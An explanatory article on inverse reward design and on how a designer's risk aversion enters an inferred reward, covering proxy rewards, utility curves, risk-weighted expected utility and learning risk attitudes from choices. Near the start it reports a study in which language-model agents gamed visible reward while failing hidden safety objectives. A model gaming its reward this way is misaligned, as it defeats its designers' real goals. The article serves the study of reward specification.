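# Double-Counted Caution in Reward Inference When the Designer Is Risk-Averse

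## A flawed reward and two reasons for caution

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from an artificial agent, using what she writes or does as evidence. One branch starts from a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and allows for the chance that the person wrote the rule badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced that branch with a story about an engineer called Alice and her robot, Rob.

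Alice wants Rob to drive to a target. She expects grass lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards reaching the target and penalises driving on grass. She forgets about lava, so when Rob meets some, its score is whatever Alice's code happens to produce, and Rob may well drive straight in.

The mistake in the lava example can also happen in ordinary tasks. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first scores flights on price alone, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant switches to the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. The assistant had never wrongly picked an overnight flight during her tests, so she did not think to penalise them, and the next time it shops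 it books a cheap overnight flight. The problem persists with better models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small grid worlds for frontier language models and found that the models collected high visible reward while doing poorly on safety objectives hidden from them.

### Rewards, returns and policies

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The reward function assigns a number to each state, and the return is the sum of those numbers over one run. In the standard set-up, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs the policy could produce.

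In one group of experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Crossing five cells of dirt to reach the target returns 5 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.5, while crossing five cells of grass returns 0. If lava scores zero because Alice never thought about it, crossing five cells of lava returns 1, so a robot that has to choose between lava and grass takes the lava.

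The function Alice wrote down is the proxy reward. The true reward is the function that ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as Alice would. She knows the true reward only implicitly, in that she could recognise a bad result if she saw one. Both terms also apply when nobody wrote the reward by hand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) counts any reward that approximates the true one as a proxy, including a neural network that engineers fit to people's choices between pairs of examples.

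### Reading the proxy as evidence

A literal-minded robot maximises the proxy. Under the 2017 paper's proposal, the robot instead treats the proxy as an observation about the true reward and interprets it in light of the environment where Alice tested it. This assumes only that Alice is reasonably good at choosing proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, and implies nothing about how her proxy performs elsewhere.

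The inference runs in three steps. For each proxy Alice could have written, the robot works out what behaviour that proxy would produce in training. It then takes a reward hypothesis, one candidate for the true reward, and computes how well that behaviour scores under it. Finally it assumes that Alice was more likely to write proxies whose behaviour scores well:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return, in training, of the behaviour the proxy produces)

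The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot gets probabilities by dividing the expression by its sum over all the proxies Alice could have chosen. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best one. The robot then uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that Alice would have written this proxy if the hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probabilities the robot assigns to the reward hypotheses after seeing the proxy.

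A toy example shows what the posterior can and cannot determine. The training map has no lava and two routes to the target, one across five cells of dirt and the other across five cells of grass. Alice can write a proxy that sends Rob over the dirt or one that sends him over the grass, and she writes the dirt proxy. Rob starts with three equally likely reward hypotheses, each giving +1 for the target, and β is 2.

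| Reward hypothesis | True return, dirt route | True return, grass route | Chance Alice writes the dirt proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt +0.1, grass −0.2, lava 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.953 | 48.8% |
| Dirt +0.1, grass −0.2, lava −10 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.953 | 48.8% |
| Dirt −0.2, grass +0.1, lava 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.047 | 2.4% |

Rob has learned a good deal about grass but nothing about lava. The lava score enters a return multiplied by the number of lava cells visited, and in training that number is zero under every policy. Each behaviour therefore has the same return under the first two hypotheses, and each proxy has the same probability. A larger β does not help. Even a perfect designer's choice of proxy would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because the perfect proxy for a lava-free map is the same whether or not she minds lava. The evidence leaves the odds between them where the prior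 put them, so they end up equally likely only if they started that way.

The result changes if the training map also has a five-cell lava route and Alice can write a third proxy that would send Rob across it. An Alice who is indifferent to lava now writes the dirt proxy with probability 0.71, because the lava route is a decent second choice, with a return of 1. An Alice who hates lava still writes the dirt proxy with probability 0.95, so seeing it is now mild evidence that she hates lava. Most of the information comes from the proxies she could have written but didn't, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how listeners take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are.

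Dividing by the sum over proxies requires solving a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have chosen, so the 2017 paper uses approximations. One of them amounts to having the robot work out what the proxy would make it do in training, then learn as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The method fails if no hypothesis on the list comes close to the truth, and it treats Alice's errors as random noise, although a real designer may have systematic blind spots. The original version also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of features such as cell counts. Mindermann and colleagues instead allow any space of true rewards over which the robot can do the Bayesian calculation.

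The approach has since spread beyond written rewards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat writing a proxy as one of many kinds of human choice, along with comparing two runs, demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. In each case the person picks from a set of options, the robot translates each option into behaviour, and the same exponential formula links the choice to the reward.

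The exponent in the formula contains an average, so the modelled Alice judges a proxy by the expected true return of the behaviour it produces, and the spread of returns around that average makes no difference to her. Models of demonstrations have the same feature. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compute a full posterior over rewards from an expert's actions. They note that their model of the expert depends on the reward only through its expectation, so the demonstrations carry information only about that expectation. If Alice dislikes gambles, models like these can represent her dislike only by building it into the reward.

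### Would Alice take this gamble?

Suppose Rob delivers parcels in a place with no lava. The ridge road has an equal chance of getting 100 parcels through or none, while the valley road gets 40 through for certain. Rob knows these odds and exactly how Alice feels about parcels. He is uncertain only about how many parcels would get through on the ridge road. This is outcome risk, and the right road depends on Alice's attitude to it.

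The ridge road delivers 50 parcels on average. Alice wants Rob to take it if she is risk-neutral about parcels, but she may prefer the valley if she is risk-averse. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, illustrates risk aversion with a 50-50 gamble between winning and losing £5,000, which has an average payoff of zero. A risk-averse person turns it down, and would still do so if the prize were slightly larger.

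The certainty equivalent measures this. It is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as a given gamble. It is calculated from her utility, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the average over a gamble is the gamble's worth to her. Suppose Alice's utility for x parcels is √x, so each extra parcel adds less than the one before. The coin toss on the ridge then has an expected utility of ½ × √0 + ½ × √100 = 5. A sure delivery of 25 parcels has the same utility, since √25 = 5. Her certainty equivalent for the ridge road is therefore 25 parcels, half the average of 50, so she prefers the valley's 40.

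Once Alice's outcomes are measured in utility, they need no further adjustment for risk. As Stefánsson points out, expected utility theory is risk-neutral about utility itself, so a sure 5 units of utility and a gamble that averages 5 are equally good. The curve of the square root already reflects all of Alice's caution. A true reward in the full sense has the same property. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the true return so that it ranks probability distributions over runs as well as single runs, and a higher expected return is always preferred. A function that meets this definition already reflects Alice's risk aversion.

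### Does Alice mind lava?

Without the coin, and with a strip of lava across the short road, Rob can predict exactly what will happen on either route. But he cannot predict how Alice would judge a run that crosses the lava, because his posterior is split almost evenly between an Alice who is indifferent to lava and one who hates it. This is Rob's uncertainty about the reward, and it is not evidence of Alice's attitude to risk.

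The clearest practical difference is that Alice can answer this question, and Mindermann and colleagues build their method on her ability to do so. Their system offers her two candidate rewards, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and another that would book an $8 daytime flight. Her choice of the second shows that she would pay to avoid flying at night. No answer of hers could tell Rob how the coin on the ridge road will land. Marklund and colleagues similarly distinguish empirical uncertainty, which is about how the world works, from what they call specification uncertainty, which comes from not having had time to write something down. In their model, all doubt about the true reward is specification uncertainty, because they assume that a person with enough time could in principle specify her own preferences. That assumption is generous, but the distinction is still useful where it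 holds only roughly.

A robot can easily confuse the two questions in its calculations. The coin gives the ridge road two possible returns at even odds, and the split posterior gives the lava road two possible returns at roughly even odds. A planner that is given only returns and probabilities cannot tell which spread comes from the world and which comes from its own uncertainty about Alice.

The term "risk-averse" adds to the confusion. In their 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it for a robot that guards against reward hypotheses under which a plan does badly (in their experiments, by planning for the worst one in a sample). An economist would more likely call this ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. The textbook chapter *Risk Aversion* lists three meanings of the term (aversion to actuarial, utility and epistemic risks) and notes that only some of them are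 compatible with maximising expected utility. "Pessimism about the reward" is a clearer name for what the robot does, and it reserves "risk aversion" for Alice's attitude to gambles.

### Ignoring her caution, or counting it twice

A robot can get Alice's risk aversion wrong in two directions, and the example of the parcel roads shows both. The first error is to ignore it. Rob sees that the ridge road averages 50 parcels and the valley road 40, so he takes the ridge. But Alice values the ridge road's gamble at only 25 guaranteed parcels, so she would have sent him through the valley.

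In the second error, Rob counts Alice's risk aversion twice. This time his reward is √x, which already includes her caution, so the toss has returns of 0 or 10. But his planner also marks down any plan whose returns are spread out, to guard against a faulty reward. Suppose it takes another square root of each return before averaging. The toss then scores ½ × √10, about 1.58, the same as a sure 6.25 parcels. Rob would therefore choose a safe road that delivers 10 parcels over the toss, although Alice would rather have the toss.

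A robot can have both attitudes without error. Rob can respect Alice's square root when he weighs the coin and still be wary of the lava because he does not know what she thinks of it. He counts caution twice when the planner also applies its wariness about the reward to the coin, where the reward is not in doubt and the square root already accounts for Alice's own caution.

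## How a designer's risk aversion becomes part of the reward

The parcel example assumed that Alice's utility was the square root of the number of parcels. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a utility curve from a person's choices between gambles, and how consistent those choices must be for one to exist.

### Building a utility from gambles

Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) describe the procedure in *What Is Risk Aversion?*. Alice prefers 100 parcels to 25, and 25 to none. An engineer offers her either 25 parcels for certain or a lottery that delivers 100 with some chance and none otherwise, and adjusts the chance until she is indifferent between them. That chance becomes the value of 25 parcels, on a scale where no parcels has value 0 and 100 parcels has value 1. Suppose the chance is 0.5 for 25 parcels, and repeating the procedure gives 0.6 for 36 parcels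 and 0.8 for 64. All these points lie on the curve √x/10, where x is the number of parcels.

The procedure works only if Alice's preferences hang together. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, list the standard conditions. She must be able to rank any two gambles, without going round in circles. If she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C must be better than B and some other gamble between them worse. Finally, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, must not change which of the two she prefers. This last condition is the independence axiom, and most of the controversy concerns it. If she meets all the conditions, there is a utility u such that she prefers gamble p to gamble q exactly when

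Σ p(x) u(x) > Σ q(x) u(x)

where p(x) is the probability that gamble p gives outcome x.

The utility is unique except for its scale and zero point. The functions u and a + bu describe the same preferences for any number a and any positive b (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025, *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*). Alice's curve could equally well be √x or 3 + 2√x. The first gives 100 parcels twice the utility of 25 (10 against 5), but the second gives 23 against 13, so "twice as good" has no meaning here. Alice is risk-averse because her curve bends, and no choice of a and b can straighten it.

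*Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2012) gives an example like the parcel roads, but with larger stakes. One plan has an even chance of earning $10 million or nothing, and another earns $4.5 million for certain. For a person whose utility for w dollars is −0.9999997^w, the gamble's certainty equivalent is only about $2.15 million, so she takes the certain $4.5 million.

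### Does the curve measure value?

Two people can give the same answers about gambles for different reasons. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of. He turns down an even chance of ending up with three copies or none, and a decision analyst concludes that he must be risk-averse. The gambler disagrees, saying that he has trained himself to be risk-neutral and refused because he has no use for a second and third copy.

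In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma distinguishes two understandings of utility. On the first, utility measures how much a person values an outcome, or how far it advances her goals. Someone who maximises expected utility can then be risk-averse about money only if extra pounds are worth less to her the more she has. For example, she can prefer a sure £100 to a 50% chance of £300 only if the first £100 is worth more to her than the next £200. If she values every pound equally and still wants the sure £100, she has what Thoma calls pure risk aversion, which expected utility theory rules out on this understanding.

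On the second understanding, which Thoma notes is popular among economists, utility is whatever function represents a person's preferences. The utility curve summarises her choices without implying anything about her reasons. Pure risk aversion bends the curve just as diminishing value does, as long as her choices meet the axioms.

The difference matters to an engineer who wants a reward function from Alice. Suppose she values each parcel equally but hates the prospect of a day with no deliveries. If he asks how good each delivery would be, she will score 100 parcels four times as high as 25, and a robot that maximises the average score will take the ridge road. If he asks her to choose between gambles, her choices will give him the square root of the number of parcels, and the robot will take the valley. She answers honestly both times. The true reward ranks gambles as Alice would, so it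 is a utility of the second kind and includes all of her consistent risk aversion, whatever its source. A reward that measures value would include only any risk aversion that comes from extra parcels being worth less to her.

Thoma argues that the standard approach to designing artificial agents assumes the value reading. Designers first write an objective that covers the system's goals and how to trade them off. For a self-driving car, the goals might be arriving quickly, saving fuel and avoiding accidents. The designers then program or train the system to maximise the expectation of that objective. The resulting agent is risk-neutral about how well it achieves its goals, and Thoma points out that people often don't acknowledge this consequence or recognise it as a choice. Many users would choose differently. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*,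 cite lottery experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13–29% were risk-neutral.

Alaoui and Penta show that expected utility theory does not tie diminishing value to risk aversion, though economists have long assumed that it does. Their thought experiment measures the value of parcels against a second good, such as hours of Alice's free time. The value f(x) of x parcels is the number of hours she would trade for them when no chance is involved. If the hours she has in hand never affect how she ranks gambles over parcels, her utility must have the form u(x) = g(f(x)), where g is either a straight line or the exponential curve g(z) = (1 − e^(−αz))/α. The parameter α measures her attitude to risk itself.

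Alice's square root fits more than one such split. It could come entirely from diminishing value, with α = 0 and f(x) = √x. Or α could be 0.05, in which case 25 parcels are worth about 5.75 hours to her and 100 parcels about 13.86. The coin toss on the ridge then averages 6.93 hours of value, more than the 5.75 for a sure 25 parcels, but her dislike of risk offsets the difference. Her choices between parcel gambles are the same under both splits, so an engineer who only needs Rob to choose as she would doesn't need to know which split is right. He needs to know only if he wants to use her risk attitude in another domain, or to explain it.

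### Risk attitude as a separate ingredient

Some philosophers think that risk attitudes do not belong in the utility function. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a new restaurant more than twice as much as an old one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting into the new restaurant and are certain of getting a table at the old one. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate books the old one. If they agree about values and probabilities, something else must explain why they choose differently.

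The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility supplies that third ingredient. It ranks the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which she is certain to get at least, and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(P(at least x₃)) × (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …

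With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², improvements that are only probable count for less, so the agent is risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that pays 200 on heads and loses 100 on tails. The bet's ordinary expected utility is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, but its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the risk-averse agent turns it down.

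Buchak's theory can be hard to tell apart from a curved utility. Suppose Alice values parcels linearly and has the risk function r(p) = p². The toss on the ridge road is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 parcels, the same as with the square-root utility. The two models agree about every gamble between some number of parcels and none. They disagree when the worst outcome is more than zero parcels. An even chance of 36 or 100 parcels is worth a sure 64 under the square-root utility, but 36 + 0.25 × 64 = 52 under the risk function.

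Some combinations of choices also fit no utility curve. The best known come from the economist Maurice Allais. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble in which ten tickets pay $5 million, 89 pay $1 million and one pays nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer ten tickets that pay $5 million to eleven that pay $1 million when all the other tickets pay nothing. Within each pair, 89 tickets pay the same on both sides, so under the independence axiom they should not affect the choice. The other eleven tickets present the same comparison in both pairs, so expected utility theory requires the same answer. Buchak's theory allows both preferences. Someone whose utility is the square root of her winnings in millions, and whose risk function is p², values the sure million at 1 and the first gamble at 0.992. In the second pair, she values the eleven tickets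 at 0.012 and the ten tickets at 0.022.

Stefánsson and Bradley raise a further difficulty for curved utilities, taken from the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever her total wealth is below $300,000. If the curve of her utility fully explains this, then with $290,000 she must also turn down an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. A curve that bends enough to explain modest caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones. This is a concern for an engineer who fits Alice's utility to small gambles and then uses it for large ones.

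Clatterbuck and colleagues favour two separate variables partly because of Allais's cases, but they would keep them separate even if a single utility could describe the same behaviour. They add a third diner, Tate, who is risk-neutral but dislikes the food at the new restaurant. Kate and Tate both book the old one, so a single number for each option could make them look alike, even though Kate's taste in food matches Nate's. Separate variables also leave open whether people care about risk for its own sake or only as part of a strategy for getting other things. In their example, a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on an extremely risky bet, which happens to pay off slightly better than a safe investment would have. The client has still lost something she values if she minds having risks taken with her savings, but not if her caution was only a strategy for having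 money.

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that attitudes to risk differ from attitudes to goods, but they reject her claim that attitudes to risk are neither beliefs nor desires. Buchak characterises a desire as an attitude that we try to make the world fit. Someone who values money linearly but prefers a certain $5 to a gamble that averages $5 wants the world to be one where he has the $5, and he will hedge and refuse bets to bring that about. That seems to be a desire by her definition. Stefánsson and Bradley therefore extend utility to chances, so a person can value a 50% chance of $100, perhaps at less than half the value of $100. They drop the rule that a gamble is worth the average value of its prizes. They think this rule involves a substantive assumption about what people may care about, namely that the chance of an outcome stops mattering to them once they know whether it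 happened.

These disagreements change what it means for Alice's caution to be "inside the reward". If Buchak is right, her caution is outside it. The reward represents only how much Alice values each outcome, and the planner has to apply her risk function to the odds. A planner that does this with a reward linear in parcels values the ridge toss correctly, at 25 parcels. But if the engineer has fitted the reward to her gambles, the reward is already the square root of the number of parcels, and her caution is counted twice. On Stefánsson and Bradley's view, her caution belongs in the reward, but the reward must score chances as well as results. The engineer can't compute that reward from a log that shows only 100 parcels delivered, because it also depends on the coin toss Rob took to deliver them.

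### Applying the curve to a whole run

Most agents collect reward over many steps, so an engineer who puts Alice's caution in a utility has to decide what the utility applies to. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to the return. They model a person as someone who follows the policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

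where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each of H steps. The reward describes the task and U describes the person's attitude to risk. A straight U gives the usual risk-neutral model, while one that flattens out, like the square root, gives a risk-averse person. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and they fix U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H, which settles the scale and zero point that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves free. Their main aim is to infer U from behaviour, but the formula can equally serve as an agent's objective.

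When there is no randomness, each policy leads to one known return. The utility function U always rises with the return, so the policy with the highest return also has the highest utility. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the best policies in this case are exactly those of a risk-neutral agent.

Once chance matters, the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, someone reaches the same decision along one of two paths. The first has already earned her €1,000 and the second nothing. She can now take a safe €50, or a risky action that sometimes pays €150 and sometimes nothing. They expect most people to play safe with an empty wallet and take the risk with a full one. The square root produces this pattern if the risky action pays out half the time:

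| Already earned | Expected utility of the safe €50 | Expected utility of the risky action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | √50 = 7.07 | ½√150 + ½√0 = 6.12 | Safe |
| €1,000 | √1,050 = 32.40 | ½√1,150 + ½√1,000 = 32.77 | Risky |

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. Here there may be no such policy, because the state is the same in both rows. Lazzati and Metelli construct an environment in which the best policy without memory falls short of the best policy overall by 0.5, where the reward for a single step is at most 1. They also asked 15 people from their lab what they would do at different levels of earnings in a five-step problem with monetary rewards, and ten gave answers that depended on how much they had earned. A model without memory could not describe those ten people's choices. However, the group was small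 and unusual, the questions were hypothetical, and the result does not show that their choices follow this particular formula.

The past matters because the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. Standard planning algorithms work backwards from the end of a run and value each state as the current reward plus the expected value of the next state, without counting past rewards. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) identifies the same obstacle for an agent that minimises costs and, like Lazzati and Metelli, addresses it by adding a running total to the state.

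For Rob, the enlarged state is his location together with the total reward collected so far. The total starts at zero, and each step adds its reward to it. In the new process, the reward is zero until the last step, when it is U applied to the final total, so Alice's risk aversion is now part of the reward. The result is again an ordinary Markov decision process, which any standard algorithm can solve.

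Tracking the running total makes the state space larger. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run, so Lazzati and Metelli round the rewards to a grid. With 100 locations, 50 steps and rewards rounded to multiples of 0.01, Rob has to plan over roughly 500,000 combined states at each step. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, extend the method to agents that discount, meaning they give later rewards less weight. They call the running total a stock and rescale it at every step to account for elapsed time. How an agent discounts can also change which gambles it takes. In one of their examples, a strongly risk-averse agent chooses a sure payoff of 20 eight moves away under one discounting scheme, but an even chance of 30 or 40 twelve moves away under another.

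The exponential curve is a special case that avoids the extra bookkeeping. As Udovichenko and colleagues explain, adding a sure amount to a gamble raises its certainty equivalent under this curve by exactly that amount. Past reward therefore does not affect any comparison, and Rob can plan step by step using certainty equivalents instead of averages. However, an agent with this utility makes the same choice whether it has €1,000 or nothing, so the curve cannot represent the pattern that Lazzati and Metelli expect of most people.

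### Curving each step is a different preference

Taking the square root of each step's reward and adding up the results would avoid the running total, but it would give Rob a different preference, even when outcomes are certain. For example, he would prefer a schedule that delivers 36 parcels on each of two days to one that delivers none on the first day and 100 on the second.

| Schedule | Total | Root of the total | Sum of the daily roots |
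|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| 36, then 36 | 72 | 8.5 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

The root of the total is higher for the first schedule, as is any increasing function of the total. The sum of roots is higher for the second because it rewards an even spread over time. Alice might want this if the parcels contain fresh food and people need to eat every day. But that is a preference about timing rather than risk aversion, since the example involves no risk.

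Curving each step can also miss real risk. Suppose a coin toss settles two days of deliveries. Under the first plan, heads brings 50 parcels each day and tails brings none, so the total is either 100 or 0. Under the second, heads brings 50 on the first day only and tails brings 50 on the second day only, so the total is always 50. The sum of daily square roots averages 7.07 for both plans, so Rob would be indifferent between them. The square root of the total averages 5 for the first plan and 7.07 for the second.

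Rob can be rewarded at every step and still receive the right total if each reward depends on what he has already delivered. Each step's reward can be the increase in U from that step's parcels. On the schedule with 36 parcels a day, the first day's reward is √36 = 6 and the second day's is √72 − √36, about 2.5, for a total of about 8.5. The second batch adds less because Rob has already delivered the first. He can take this into account only if his state includes the running total.

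### What simple rewards cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce a utility of the return only if that utility is linear. Without a running total, then, no formula for such a reward can capture risk aversion about the total.

The result depends on what "reproduce" means. Skalse and Abate require the new reward to rank all policies in the same order as the utility does. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward would exist for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They use the stricter standard because agents rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly. The weaker standard would not help with the wallet example, where the best policy depends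 on past earnings.

Some reward inference methods, including the original version of inverse reward design, narrow the options further by considering only weighted sums of features. If the only relevant feature is the number of parcels delivered, every reward hypothesis has the form w × parcels. The ridge road then has an expected return of 50w and the valley road 40w. No positive weight makes the valley better, so none of Rob's hypotheses describes the cautious Alice, however much evidence he collects. If the features also include terrain, Rob can explain her choice of the valley by concluding that she dislikes ridges. That conclusion would be wrong, and it would mislead him on a ridge road with no risk.

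Extra features can help if the designer thinks of the right ones. Suppose Rob's list includes a penalty of k for a run that delivers nothing. The ridge toss is then worth 50 − k/2, and Rob takes the valley for any k above 20. At k = 50 the toss is worth 25 parcels, as it is under Alice's square root. But the match holds only for gambles like that one. The penalty never applies to an even chance of 36 or 100 parcels, so Rob values that gamble at its average of 68, while Alice would trade it for a sure 64. A feature equal to the square root of the final total would match Alice on both gambles, but Rob would again need to keep count of what he has delivered to compute it.

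## Telling risk aversion apart from values when learning a reward

A robot that learns from Alice's choices doesn't already know how she feels about gambles, unlike an engineer who writes a curved utility or a penalty for an empty run. When she refuses a gamble, she may think the bad outcome is very bad, or she may dislike taking chances.

### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose Rob finds that Alice is indifferent between 40 parcels for certain and a lottery with about a 63% chance of 100 parcels and otherwise none. If no parcels has value 0 and 100 parcels has value 1, her answer fits both of these explanations:

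| Explanation | Value of 40 parcels | Weight she gives a 63% chance |
|---|---|---|
| An empty run is very bad | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| She dislikes gambles | 0.40 | 0.63² = 0.40 |

If she minds empty runs, the first 40 parcels give her most of the value of 100, and she uses the probabilities unchanged. If she dislikes gambles, every parcel is worth the same to her, and she applies Buchak's risk function, r(p) = p², to the probabilities. Rob can't tell which is true because he has one equation with two unknowns, how she values parcels and how she weighs risk.

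A learner that assumes risk neutrality avoids this problem by fixing the weight of a 63% chance at 0.63. It can then adjust only the value of the outcome, so it attributes Alice's refusal entirely to the reward. This is harmless while Rob faces only lotteries between some number of parcels and none, where the two explanations predict the same choices, but it matters when the outcomes are certain. Suppose 60 extra parcels, on top of a sure 40, would use up fuel that Alice values at 0.5 on the same scale. The extra parcels are worth 0.37 if she minds empty runs and 0.60 if she dislikes gambles, so Rob should burn the fuel only in the second case.

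Choices reveal even less when there are only two possible outcomes. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, point out that a person who faces only two levels of cost will always pick the action with the lowest chance of the higher cost. In their model she does this whatever the two costs are and however much she dislikes risk, so her choices reveal neither. A learner needs at least three outcomes to learn anything about either.

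### A test with simulated pedestrians

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested how much the assumption of risk neutrality costs a learner. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces. The robot had seven actions to choose from, such as slowing down or steering forward and to the left. Because the same action could turn out differently each time, they simulated every action 50 times in each scene. Each run produced five measurements, and the true reward was a weighted sum of them:

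| Measurement | True weight |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| How far the robot made pedestrians deviate | −0.20 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Synthetic users then compared pairs of actions. The probability that a user preferred action A to action B was

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

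where V is the value the user gives to an action, taking all 50 outcomes into account, and β measures how consistently the user picks the better one.

Some of the users were risk-neutral, so V was the average reward. The others followed cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's model of how people choose. In this model, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Tung and colleagues used two versions of these users. One had Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, under which a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and the other had a stronger aversion to losses, with a factor of 3.

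Prospect theory also changes how probabilities are weighted. The weight of a probability p was exp(−(−ln p)^γ), which exaggerates rare events when γ is below 1. A collision in one run out of 50 has a 2% chance, but the exponents in the two profiles weight it as if its chance were between 8% and 14%. A learner that takes the 2% at face value can match this only by treating the collision itself as several times worse.

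Tung and colleagues trained two kinds of learner on the comparisons. A risk-neutral learner estimated only the five weights, while a prospect-theory learner estimated the weights and the user's attitude to risk together. They then tested both on scenes neither had trained on and measured regret, the gap in value between the action the true user model would choose and the action the learned model picked.

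When the users followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the risk-neutral learner's regret stayed higher. When the users were risk-neutral, the risk-neutral learner did best. Tung and colleagues expected this because the extra parameters add unneeded flexibility and can make learning less efficient. An engineer who models risk attitudes as a precaution may therefore need more data if the users turn out to be risk-neutral.

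The experiment had no human subjects, and Tung and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Their cautious users followed prospect theory, which is also what the prospect-theory learner assumed. The result therefore shows that an accurate model of the user helps, but not that prospect theory accurately describes people.

Regret is also an indirect measure of the confusion between risk and values. A risk-neutral learner with all five weights exactly right would still make some wrong choices for a prospect-theory user, because it would average over the odds in a way the user does not. Tung and colleagues suggest that the learner accounts for cautious choices by distorting the weights. That seems likely, but they report regret and not the estimated weights, which would have shown any distortion directly.

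### Reading caution into a driver's values

An older driving study, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), does report the weights. It extends a method that three of the team, including Anirudha Majumdar, had presented with Ajay Mandlekar earlier that year. The researchers asked ten people in a driving simulator to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car carried on, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The drivers knew about the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. Each driver had one minute for practice, one for training data and one for the test.

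Singh and colleagues modelled the drivers with coherent risk measures, which turn an uncertain cost into a single number and satisfy four axioms. One axiom, for example, requires that a plan that never costs more than another must not count as riskier. A standard theorem shows that every such measure has the form

ρ(Z) = the largest value of E_q[Z] over all q in P

where Z is the uncertain cost, P is a set of probability distributions, and E_q is the average under distribution q. The driver acts as if the worst distribution in P were the true one. If P contains only the true probabilities, the driver is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, the driver plans for the worst case.

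In the set inferred for one very cautious driver, the chance of braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, but the true chance was 0.3. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver's following distance 22% more accurately than a risk-neutral model did. Across all ten drivers, the improvement ranged from 2.6% to 22% and was small for those who drove as if they were risk-neutral.

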